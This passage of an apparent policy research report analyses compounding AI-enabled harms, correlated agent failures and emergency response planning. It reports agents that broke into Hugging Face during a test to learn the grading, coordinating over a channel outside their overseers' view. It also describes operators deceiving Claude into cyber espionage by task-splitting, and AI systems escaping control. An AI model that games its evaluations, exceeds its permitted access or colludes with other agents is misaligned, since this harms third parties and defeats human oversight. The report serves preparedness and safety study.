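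A country could not easily tell from its own history whether its harms were independent or clustered in bad years, because each harm on its own would have the same record in both cases. The chance of going thirty years without two harms in the same year would be 43 per cent if the harms were independent and 14 per cent if there were bad years. AI-enabled harms also lack the detailed records that Murphy and colleagues used for generators.

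Modelers often assume independence for convenience. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that current methods cannot handle the number of variables in AI risk or the interactions between them. Simpler models of cyber risk split it into factors, such as how often attackers try and how much a break-in costs, and often treat those factors as independent or only weakly correlated.

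### Damage that carries over

In the invented example, each year starts afresh. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers what happens if the damage carries over. Existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. Most accounts of how AI could cause this describe what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal and seizing the resources it needs.

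Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions. None threatens humanity by itself, but each leaves economies, governments and public trust a little weaker. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then AI-made falsehoods have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, and people who expect to be watched keep their opinions to themselves.

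In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, which sets off riots. People who no longer trust the news turn on one another, making it harder to restore order. Minor faults in the AI systems that run health care and communications get worse in the turmoil. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

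Suppose, in the same example, that earlier harms have made bad years twice as common, one in five instead of one in ten. The average number of harms a year rises by half, from 0.30 to 0.45, but the expected loss rises by about 70 per cent, from 0.62 to 1.07, because more of the harms now overlap. If the damage also wore down the responders, the loss from a further harm would rise above 5.

Kasirzadeh offers the storm as a thought experiment and gives no probabilities. There is good evidence that slow damage makes a later shock worse, for example from Puerto Rico's neglected grid, but much less that such a process could end in permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. Covid-19 is evidence that a shock can spread everywhere quickly, but most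 countries recovered from it, so it does little to show that a connected world cannot recover. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, limited to catastrophes, which fits the evidence better.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that monitors could watch for critical thresholds as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. This is more a research programme than an answer, since she leaves open where the thresholds lie. She makes a stronger criticism of current practice, describing a "risk fragmentation problem" in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harms can build up unnoticed. The same criticism applies to the separate categories in AI companies' safety frameworks.

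Some of this predates Kasirzadeh's paper. The entry *Compound existential risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites a 2019 essay by Ozy Brennan on combinations of risks. The events that combine need not be existential. In the entry's example, climate change worsens international tensions, which then set off a race to build AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, adopts Kasirzadeh's terms, dividing systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. It lists mass unemployment, concentrated power and growing human dependence on AI as accumulative. These changes are slow and don't trigger an emergency response. They bear on compound crises mainly by affecting how strong a society is when faster harms arrive.

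Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that interactions between harms always increase the total harm. In their example of a harmful loop, a communications failure hampers emergency crews, which delays the repair of the communications. But responses can also dampen a disruption, and spare equipment, alternative suppliers and independent operators can stop it from spreading, much as a separate cloud system kept Ireland's vaccinations going. A mathematical study by Buldyrev and colleagues found that two networks that depend on each other fail more easily than either would alone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this result can be applied to a real power grid only if someone has established what depends on the grid and which protections are in place.

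They add that if harms affect one another, the 10 per cent chance and the cost of 1 that the worked example takes as given may themselves be wrong, because a team that studied one harm in isolation estimated them for a world without the others. Correcting the total then means re-estimating each harm's chance and cost.

### AI agents that fail together

Growing use of AI agents could add another common cause of harm, because a single model can run as thousands of copies. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a few similar models, since only well-funded companies can afford to train the best ones. Those agents would share weaknesses, so agents that each pass the same tests alone may still fail at the same time.

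Forecasting offers a way to measure how much correlation matters. Suppose N forecasters make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average forecast is only as accurate as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them matched about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between agents on different models the correlation was about 0.40, and ten matched about 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, which is just under 1.5 for agents on the same model.

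The ten agents traded with one another in a simulated prediction market and were right 67.6 per cent of the time, against 70.2 per cent for one agent working alone. The gap is within the margin of error, but the group gained nothing from its size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests why even rival companies' models make similar errors: they learn from much the same internet text, companies refine them with human feedback in similar ways, and they have similar architectures.

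Many safety protections rely on layers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that such designs assume the layers fail under different conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how that assumption can break down in software that AI models write, defend and test. A model that tends to introduce a flaw may also tend to miss it when checking the code. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed together. The experiment repeated one from the 1980s by Knight and Leveson, whose human programmers also made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. AI could make this problem larger by replacing many differently trained people with a few models.

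*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as correct. One study it cites tested a team of agents made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A bad initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors that reached them. Hammond and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. The share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 by the eighth rewrite. An independent check between two steps can stop an error from spreading, but it helps much less if the checker is another copy of the model that made the error.

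Agreement between agents can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value was 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. But when every agent was given the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error in a market with only AI traders rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Without the misleading comments, every order the agents placed had moved the price in the right direction. With them, one of the three models got the direction right only 42 per cent of the time.

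This evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether the agents followed instructions. Each simulated market also contained only copies of a single model, so the test did not show whether a mix of models would have resisted better.

Ross and colleagues also compared seven models across 64 trading scenarios, after removing the part of each model's behaviour explained by the gap between price and value. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of the models could remove only about half of the remaining variation. Some of that variation may be sensible reactions to other information in the scenarios rather than error, and the comparison covers only 21 pairs. Still, the pattern agrees with what Kim and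 colleagues found on multiple-choice tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on how copies of one model behave outside a simulation comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. METR published it that August, after its team had spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

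Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was graded. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group.

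A shared model does not fully explain why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the message board, and METR gives no indication that those agents attacked Hugging Face on their own. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Hundreds dropped other projects within hours on 11 July, after one agent posted a first success. One agent had already spent days handing out assignments, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. METR judged that the group reached several goals that an agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

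The agents acted together because they had the same dispositions, a similar problem and a channel between them. The figure of 90 per cent shows the limits of testing agents one at a time. An assessor who did so might have recorded a modest tendency to break rules, but would have had no reason to expect several hundred agents to join one attack at the same time. The figure does not show how an average copy of the model would behave, because agents that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat.

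The investigation had a related weakness because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse records that were too long for people to read. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught any, and it found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reviewing. A reviewer that was not a copy of a participant would have been a better safeguard.

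Using one model also simplified part of the response. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, which dealt with most of the agents at once. No hospital or bank depended on that model, so switching it off interrupted no essential service.

### Objections to compounding

Years with two or more harms can be rare and still account for most of the expected loss. Two events together can never be more likely than either one alone, and elaborate scenarios often sound more plausible than they are. In the worked example, single-harm years outnumber years with two or more harms even when there are bad years. But with both bad years and damaging overlaps, the 6.4 per cent of years with two or more harms account for 75 per cent of the expected loss. Responders also face a higher risk of further harms once one has occurred. In a year when the cyberattack happens,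 each of the other harms has a 32.5 per cent chance, more than three times its average. Planners should still not neglect single harms. Stopping one also removes every overlap that includes it, so preventing single harms seldom conflicts with reducing overlaps.

Overlapping harms can also affect the same people. Adding the Texans who lost power in February 2021 to those who lost safe water, for example, would count many households twice. Someone who dies in an epidemic cannot also die from a hospital computer outage. If each further harm did only half as much damage as the first, the expected loss in the example would be 0.29 with independent harms and 0.26 with bad years, slightly below the separate models' total of 0.30.

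This objection is correct for any loss a person can suffer only once, and a careful assessor would count such losses across all the harms together. It doesn't cover victims who appear in none of the separate estimates, such as the extra patients in San Diego who gave up waiting at hospitals the ransomware had not hit. Models of the attacked hospitals, or of neighboring hospitals in an ordinary month, would have missed them. Overlap can lower or raise the total, depending on which effect is larger, and the direction may differ for deaths, money and lost services.

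The third objection is that a first shock puts people on guard. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Texas has also come through later winter storms much better than it did in 2021. If the first harm of a year always prevented the other two, and each still had a 10 per cent chance overall, no year would have more than one. The separate models' total of 0.30 would then be exactly right, however expensive a second harm would have been.

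Such protection takes time to build, which Puerto Rico did not have between Irma and Maria, and it must fit the next harm. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the day of the agents' last significant attack on Hugging Face. A company that tightens its tests of AI agents does nothing to prepare hospitals for an outbreak. The objection is strongest for similar harms that strike years apart and weak for different harms in the same fortnight, which make up a compound crisis.

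The most serious objection is that anyone can inflate a total by imagining links between harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example in which an AI race causes geopolitical tension, which leads an authoritarian government to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Each step is conceivable, but if a scenario has five steps and each has an even chance, all five will happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Kasirzadeh's storm has more than five steps. The losses that would be multiplied by these probabilities are just as uncertain. *Dark Speculation* (2025) observes that each class of AI catastrophe may have its own distribution of losses, and that nobody knows how likely the most extreme losses are.

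But leaving a link out is also a guess that its strength is zero, and the cases from Texas and San Diego show that this guess is sometimes wrong. An assessor who uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it, at least has to write every link down. Jackson and colleagues recommend no single method, and they note that such networks become hard to compute as they grow and that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them. An assessor can still report the total in stages, adding one assumption at a time and giving the evidence for it. For the invented country, the total would be 0.30 for the harms taken separately, 0.42 once a second harm does more damage because responders are busy, and 0.62 once bad years are added as a common cause. A reader who accepts that responders get busy but doubts the common cause can stop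 at 0.42.

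## Which responders simultaneous AI-enabled attacks would compete for

In the invented country, a second harm does five times as much damage as the first because responders are already busy. That holds only if both harms need the same responders. A cyberattack and an outbreak could hit one city in the same week and still need mostly different staff.

### Government cyber teams

In the United States, CISA is the agency that helps states, utilities and companies defend their networks. It had 3,387 employees before President Trump took office in January 2025 and 2,389 by mid-December, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). Madhu Gottumukkala, then its acting head, told Congress that it had "the required staff" and had lost 7.5 per cent of its people to attrition in 2025. The headcount fell by nearly 30 per cent, so his figure must leave out many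 of the departures.

By June 2026, CISA had about 2,200 staff left. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the ideal number was 2,800 (CyberScoop, *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels*, 2026). He also said that month that the agency was "about half-staffed", which would mean it needed about 4,400. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, 2026). Yet the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts.

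Most of these employees would not go to a hacked hospital, since the total includes staff who work on physical security and emergency communications. The loss of experience may matter more than the headcount. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the people who left as mainly senior career officials. One of them had been the driving force behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware, according to Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). State and local officials and industry leaders told a senator that CISA had become less responsive. An industry source told Axios that companies were no longer sure whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

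Warner and most of the lawmakers who asked GAO to examine the cuts are Democrats, but the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee has also said he is concerned. Some of the damage may already be being undone. John Zangardi, a former chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security, said morale had recovered under Nick Andersen, who became acting director in February 2026.

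### Private response firms

Government teams mostly warn, advise and coordinate, while private firms do much of the work of expelling intruders and restoring systems. In November 2026 those firms were already turning customers away. Hospitals, banks and power companies all hire from the same small group of firms, so two attacks on unrelated industries can leave the victims competing for one team. An overbooked firm will probably serve customers with standing contracts first. Ireland's health service had no such contracts in 2021, and a hospital without one could be served last during a busy week.

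### Call centres, hospitals and laboratories

The National Emergency Number Association has long estimated that Americans make roughly 240 million emergency calls a year. Nearly every harm that frightens or injures people adds to the total, and so do power cuts and network failures. The national figure is a poor guide to spare capacity because each call centre answers for its own area, so one in Denver can be overwhelmed while the rest of the country is quiet.

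An outbreak sends patients to hospitals, and a cyberattack on one hospital sends patients to neighbouring ones, as happened in San Diego. Emergency departments also see people who are healthy but worried, so rumours can increase demand on hospitals too.

A small attack can overwhelm public health laboratories. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, but American laboratories tested more than 125,000 samples in response, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because any white powder might have been anthrax. A laboratory must do much the same work for a hoax as for a real attack until the result comes back. If AI made convincing threats easier to write, it could therefore use up laboratory time without helping anyone make a pathogen.

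### The officials who decide

Agencies can borrow nurses or hire more call-takers, but they cannot easily add people with the authority to close a port or shut down a network. In Denver in 2000, adding people to the conference calls slowed decisions.

In the United States, the homeland security secretary oversees both CISA and FEMA. If a hurricane struck during a large cyberattack, the two agencies would send different teams but bring their disputes to the same office. Both also depend on the department's budget, so a dispute over its funding can hamper preparation for several kinds of emergency. During a funding lapse in April 2026, Andersen told Congress that CISA could not do many of its usual preparations and that its resources were "more limited than I would like" (Nextgov, *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown*, 2026).

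CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. In November, Starks reported that Nick Andersen was nearing the legal limit on his time as acting director (*Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director would find it easier to win White House support for CISA's priorities. That advantage matters more when several agencies want the president's attention in the same hour.

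CISA has tried to limit the demands on its leaders' attention. On 11 November, the day before Microsoft's email failed, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described new guidance for staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks and CISA's ability to respond.

### Where the demands overlap

The table gives a rough judgement, based on the cases so far, of which responders deal with each harm. "Main" means that they deal with the harm directly. "Some" means that they deal with its side effects, such as patients turned away from a hacked hospital.

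| | Cyberattack | Disease outbreak | False calls and rumours | AI system out of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cyber teams | Main | – | Some | Main |
| Private response firms | Main | – | – | Main |
| Emergency call centres | Some | Some | Main | Some |
| Hospitals | Some | Main | Some | Some |
| Public health laboratories | – | Main | Some | – |
| Senior officials | Main | Main | Some | Main |

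A cyberattack and an escaped AI system would compete most directly for the same responders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left the same kind of evidence as human hackers, and investigators had to trace what they had reached. An outbreak needs almost none of the same specialists, so it would compete with a cyberattack mainly for hospital beds and the attention of senior officials.

### What AI has already changed

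In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Their software then split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless alone, and Claude worked on several targets in parallel.

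Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. One operator who spends ten minutes reviewing every four hours of Claude's work could in principle keep 24 intrusions going at once. A human hacking team would need far more people to do that, and defenders still need a separate investigation for each victim.

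The campaign was less successful than its scale suggests. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group wanted secrets, so it had no reason to disrupt anything or overload responders. But an organisation that learns it was a target has to find out whether the intruders got in, so even failed attempts create work for investigators. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation.

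Broader evidence of rising demand is more recent. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents in which attackers used AI agent software meant for security testing, running it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

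The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, so many of the attacks are preventable and fall on organisations that neglect basic security. Those organisations probably have the fewest specialists of their own. The NCSC's finding supports the idea that a shared capability can raise several threats together, but it does not show how many extra cases reached the response firms.

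### Rumours after Hurricane Helene

False information has already interrupted an emergency response. After Hurricane Helene flooded western North Carolina in September 2024, rumours spread that FEMA would give survivors no more than $750, was seizing their land and had spent its disaster money on migrants. FEMA, already short of staff, set up a web page to answer the rumours.

On 12 October, federal workers in Rutherford County had to leave the area after a report that truckloads of armed militia were hunting FEMA staff. The sheriff's office arrested one man, who had a rifle and a handgun, and concluded that he had acted alone. For a few days, FEMA teams that had been going door to door to help people apply for aid worked from fixed sites instead. The visits mattered more than usual that month because so many calls to FEMA went unanswered.

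The report of a militia was false, but managers could not ignore it without risking their workers' lives. So a false report can take responders away from their work even when nobody believes it for long. The rumours about money did different damage, since someone who thinks FEMA will take their land may never apply for help.

AI played only a small part in North Carolina. One AI-made picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a flood spread widely, but people invented most of the rumours without AI. Hurricane Helene shows how false information hinders responders, but it is weaker evidence that AI will make the problem much worse. The same rumours could have spread during a cyberattack or an epidemic, when the authorities would also have had less reliable information to answer them with.

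### What tests and warnings suggest

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy to be its hardest hacking test so far. Unlike in AISI's earlier networks, the designers planted no weaknesses for the models to find. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no passwords for its Windows systems, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research section.

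AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

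At the median cost, attempts on 100 such networks would total about $17,000, and an attacker could run them all in the same week. Restoring a single real network can take months, as it did in Ireland. The cost of attacking many places at once may therefore fall much faster than the cost of repairing them.

Real networks would not fall as easily as this comparison suggests. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits of the test:

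- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which the public versions have.
- The network had automatic protection on each computer, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the ones that faced outwards.
- The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on, so the result may not carry over to them.

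The test had no defenders, but this is less of a flaw if the question is what happens once responders are busy, because a compound crisis could leave a security team tired or absent. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it thought that bigger budgets or human guidance might improve the results.

For now, an ordinary criminal can't use Astra this way unless its safeguards fail. Open models may catch up. AISI found that in 2025 they trailed the best models by six to ten months on hacking tasks and that the lag has since narrowed, but those measurements predate the latest jumps in ability. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

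The warning about emergency calls has the least evidence behind it. Reddish (2025), in *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, argued that AI could soon overwhelm fire and ambulance services with false emergency calls that sound just like real ones. In one of his scenarios, a fire department that has received nine fake calls about burning buildings is unsure whether to send a full crew to the tenth. In another, someone uses a clone of the station officer's voice to send a fire crew across town for training just before a real fire.

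If each false fire report occupies an engine for half an hour, just eight an hour would keep all four of a town's engines busy. Forty an hour would occupy all 20 engines in the five towns of the mutual aid example, leaving none to lend.

Reddish worked for the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI regulation, and his article gives no example of AI-made calls swamping a real service. He cites a tabletop exercise the group held with Fairfax County, Virginia, in January 2025. Before it, 87 per cent of the emergency responders surveyed were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about AI disrupting their work. Afterwards, the great majority were much more concerned and believed such disruption could happen within six months. This change shows that the scenarios were persuasive, but it is poor evidence about timing because the organisers chose the scenarios to display what AI could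 do.

### Why responders might cope

AI can increase response capacity as well as the demand for it. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. The British government is testing advanced models for its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from its cyber coordination centre. If AI can read logs and sort serious alerts from minor ones, it would help most with the work that Ireland's health service was weakest at.

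However, attackers may benefit from AI sooner. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server. A hospital that lets an agent change its network without supervision risks causing the outage it wants to prevent, as hurried patches did at the NSA. Extra AI help also does not supply the beds, ambulances and laboratories that an outbreak needs.

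Attackers rarely coordinate. The two gangs that hit Costa Rica struck six weeks apart, and nothing suggests that the San Diego attack was connected to the one in Ireland two weeks later. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals, so it seems unlikely to make them coordinate more.

Attacks can overload responders without being coordinated. Suppose a response firm has ten teams, each case occupies one team for two weeks on average, and victims of unrelated attacks call at random times. With three new cases a week, about one victim in ten has to wait for a team. If cases rise by 50 per cent, to four and a half a week, two in three have to wait. With five a week, the queue grows without limit.

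The best reason to expect less strain is that many harms need different specialists. An outbreak needs virologists and contact tracers, while a cyberattack on a bank needs engineers who can restore its servers. As with Denver and Portsmouth in the TOPOFF exercise, a country might handle an outbreak and a cyberattack together better than two cyberattacks of the same size, provided the cyberattack didn't affect hospitals.

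## Planning by response capability instead of by threat

Most emergency plans are written for a single threat and list the people who respond to it. When two emergencies happen at once, two plans apply, and someone has to decide which emergency gets the shared staff first. Existing plans differ in how clearly they identify that person.

### The American cyber plan

The main American plan for large cyberattacks, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, dates from 2016. That July, before the government had finished it, official advisers warned that the country was badly prepared for simultaneous attacks on power, telecommunications and banking. *DHS urged to update preparations for multiple cyberattacks* (Behr, 2016) reported that they had an attack in Ukraine in mind. In December 2015, hackers attacked three utilities there, cutting off power to about 225,000 people, and jammed the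 utilities' phone lines, which disrupted repairs. Robert Dix, who had worked on an earlier version of the American plan, told Behr that nobody knew who would lead the response, and recalled that one dispute over who was in charge had almost become a fistfight.

CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) divides the work among agencies. CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, and a centre under the director of national intelligence supplies intelligence. Victims manage the effects on their own operations, and the government normally stays out of that part if the victim is a private company. The 2016 plan divides the work in much the same way. Matthews still described the revision as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (November 2026).

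Officials grade each incident from zero (white) to five (black). The plan begins to apply at level two, when an incident could have wider consequences. At level three, officials expect measurable harm, for example to national security, public safety or the economy, and can set up a group to coordinate the agencies. Level five means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The agencies agree on the grade, and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, settles disagreements. The draft lists a national process for scoring severity as one of the tasks still to be done.

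The plan handles a coordinated attack better than unrelated incidents that happen at once. If one enemy hit the grid, the phone network and the banks, officials could treat the attacks as related, grade them together and set up one coordinating group. But the definition covers groups of incidents only if they are related. The 2016 plan makes coordinating groups "incident specific", so two serious but unrelated attacks would probably each get one, and CISA, the FBI and the intelligence centre would have to lead parts of both responses. Several unrelated level-two incidents would not add up to a level three, however much work they made. Officials found no connection between the outages of November 2026, so they would have had to grade them separately.

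When a cyberattack also causes physical damage, the plan covers only the cyber part and leaves the rest to the government's ordinary disaster procedures. The cyber group then joins the group that manages the physical effects. This rule assumes a single incident with both kinds of effect. If a hurricane struck during an unrelated cyberattack, a dispute over shared resources would go up to the White House, where the president's homeland security adviser chairs a cyber policy group that can work with other National Security Council groups. The adviser would be in charge, but is one of the few officials whom no agency can duplicate.

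Help from outside the lead agencies is also conditional. The armed forces can assist with a cyberattack on civilian systems, but under the draft, this depends on which forces are ready and what other missions need. Agencies must also have procedures for incidents that exceed their normal capacity, with dedicated leaders, staff and rooms. These procedures let an agency reassign staff quickly but do not add staff.

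### Plans for AI systems that escape control

If a hacker uses an AI model to break into a network, the cyber plan applies. The US government has published separate guidance for AI systems that act without instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST (the government's standards agency), NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring AI agents, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting and notifying the government.

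The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, so it covers only their part of the emergency response. It also excludes actions that an operator or attacker told the agent to take. In the first hours nobody may know whether an attacker gave the order, a problem the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced. A developer and CISA could therefore follow different documents while responding to the same event.

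CISA's role in a response led from the White House is also unclear. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported that the task force did not include the agency. Experts warned that this could make it harder for the group to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. If the task force directed the response to an AI system that had got into power companies' networks, the agency that normally helps those companies would not be a member.

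*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* summarises several proposals by RAND researchers, all of which address this one kind of emergency. Somani and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for preparing organisations and coordinating the many parties involved. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) outlined how governments could start planning and which institutions they would need. Vermeer (2025) examined three global last resorts: fighting the escaped system with more limited "tool" AI, shutting down the internet, and destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) proposed preventive security systems that rest on physical limits, so that even a superintelligent system would have to try methods that might well fail or be noticed, such as persuading people to help it.

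*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026, covers something closer to a compound crisis. It separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen when many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise them. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers that engineers install beforehand and that trip automatically, like a halt in stock market trading. An adversarial system can adapt to whatever people do, so officials would need increasingly drastic steps that they authorise one by one.

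The paper sorts the steps into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI system computing power. In the most severe, officials shut down power or production and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. They must also remove the threat before restoring services, because the system might have hidden dormant copies of itself.

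The two more severe classes would create a second emergency, so the paper recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and the power system in advance. It argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it. The same preparation would help in an ordinary blackout, so it is useful even to people who doubt that AI will escape control. This leaves open what happens if the two emergencies are unrelated. A circuit breaker would trip in the same way even if a storm had already filled the hospitals. The drastic steps would need approval from national security officials, who might be busy with the storm.

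### China's general system

China has included AI in its general emergency system. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as needing "mass monitoring and prevention". The country's emergency law divides every response into preparation, monitoring, rescue, and rebuilding. A guide to emergencies involving generative AI, issued in September 2025, uses the same four phases and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

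The common system should make it easier for officials who have managed floods or epidemics to work with those handling an AI failure. But listing these emergencies together does not settle who gets the engineers or the hospital beds first. Zhang and colleagues add that China's AI rules have so far dealt mostly with harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. They propose that China require AI developers to adopt frontier safety policies, a preventive measure they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

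Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally. It also found clear weaknesses in incident reporting, emergency response and exercises across borders. Some governments may have secret plans that such a review would miss.

### Rating capabilities against many scenarios

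Governments can instead start planning from what they must be able to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts disagree too widely about AI for governments to rely on ranking threats by likelihood. Even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as planned. But without knowing how likely a case is, officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. They can do this with an invented case, such as a model that copies itself to rented computers. Mengesha and colleagues object that earlier plans for AI emergencies, including RAND's, cover one kind of crisis in depth and neglect the others.

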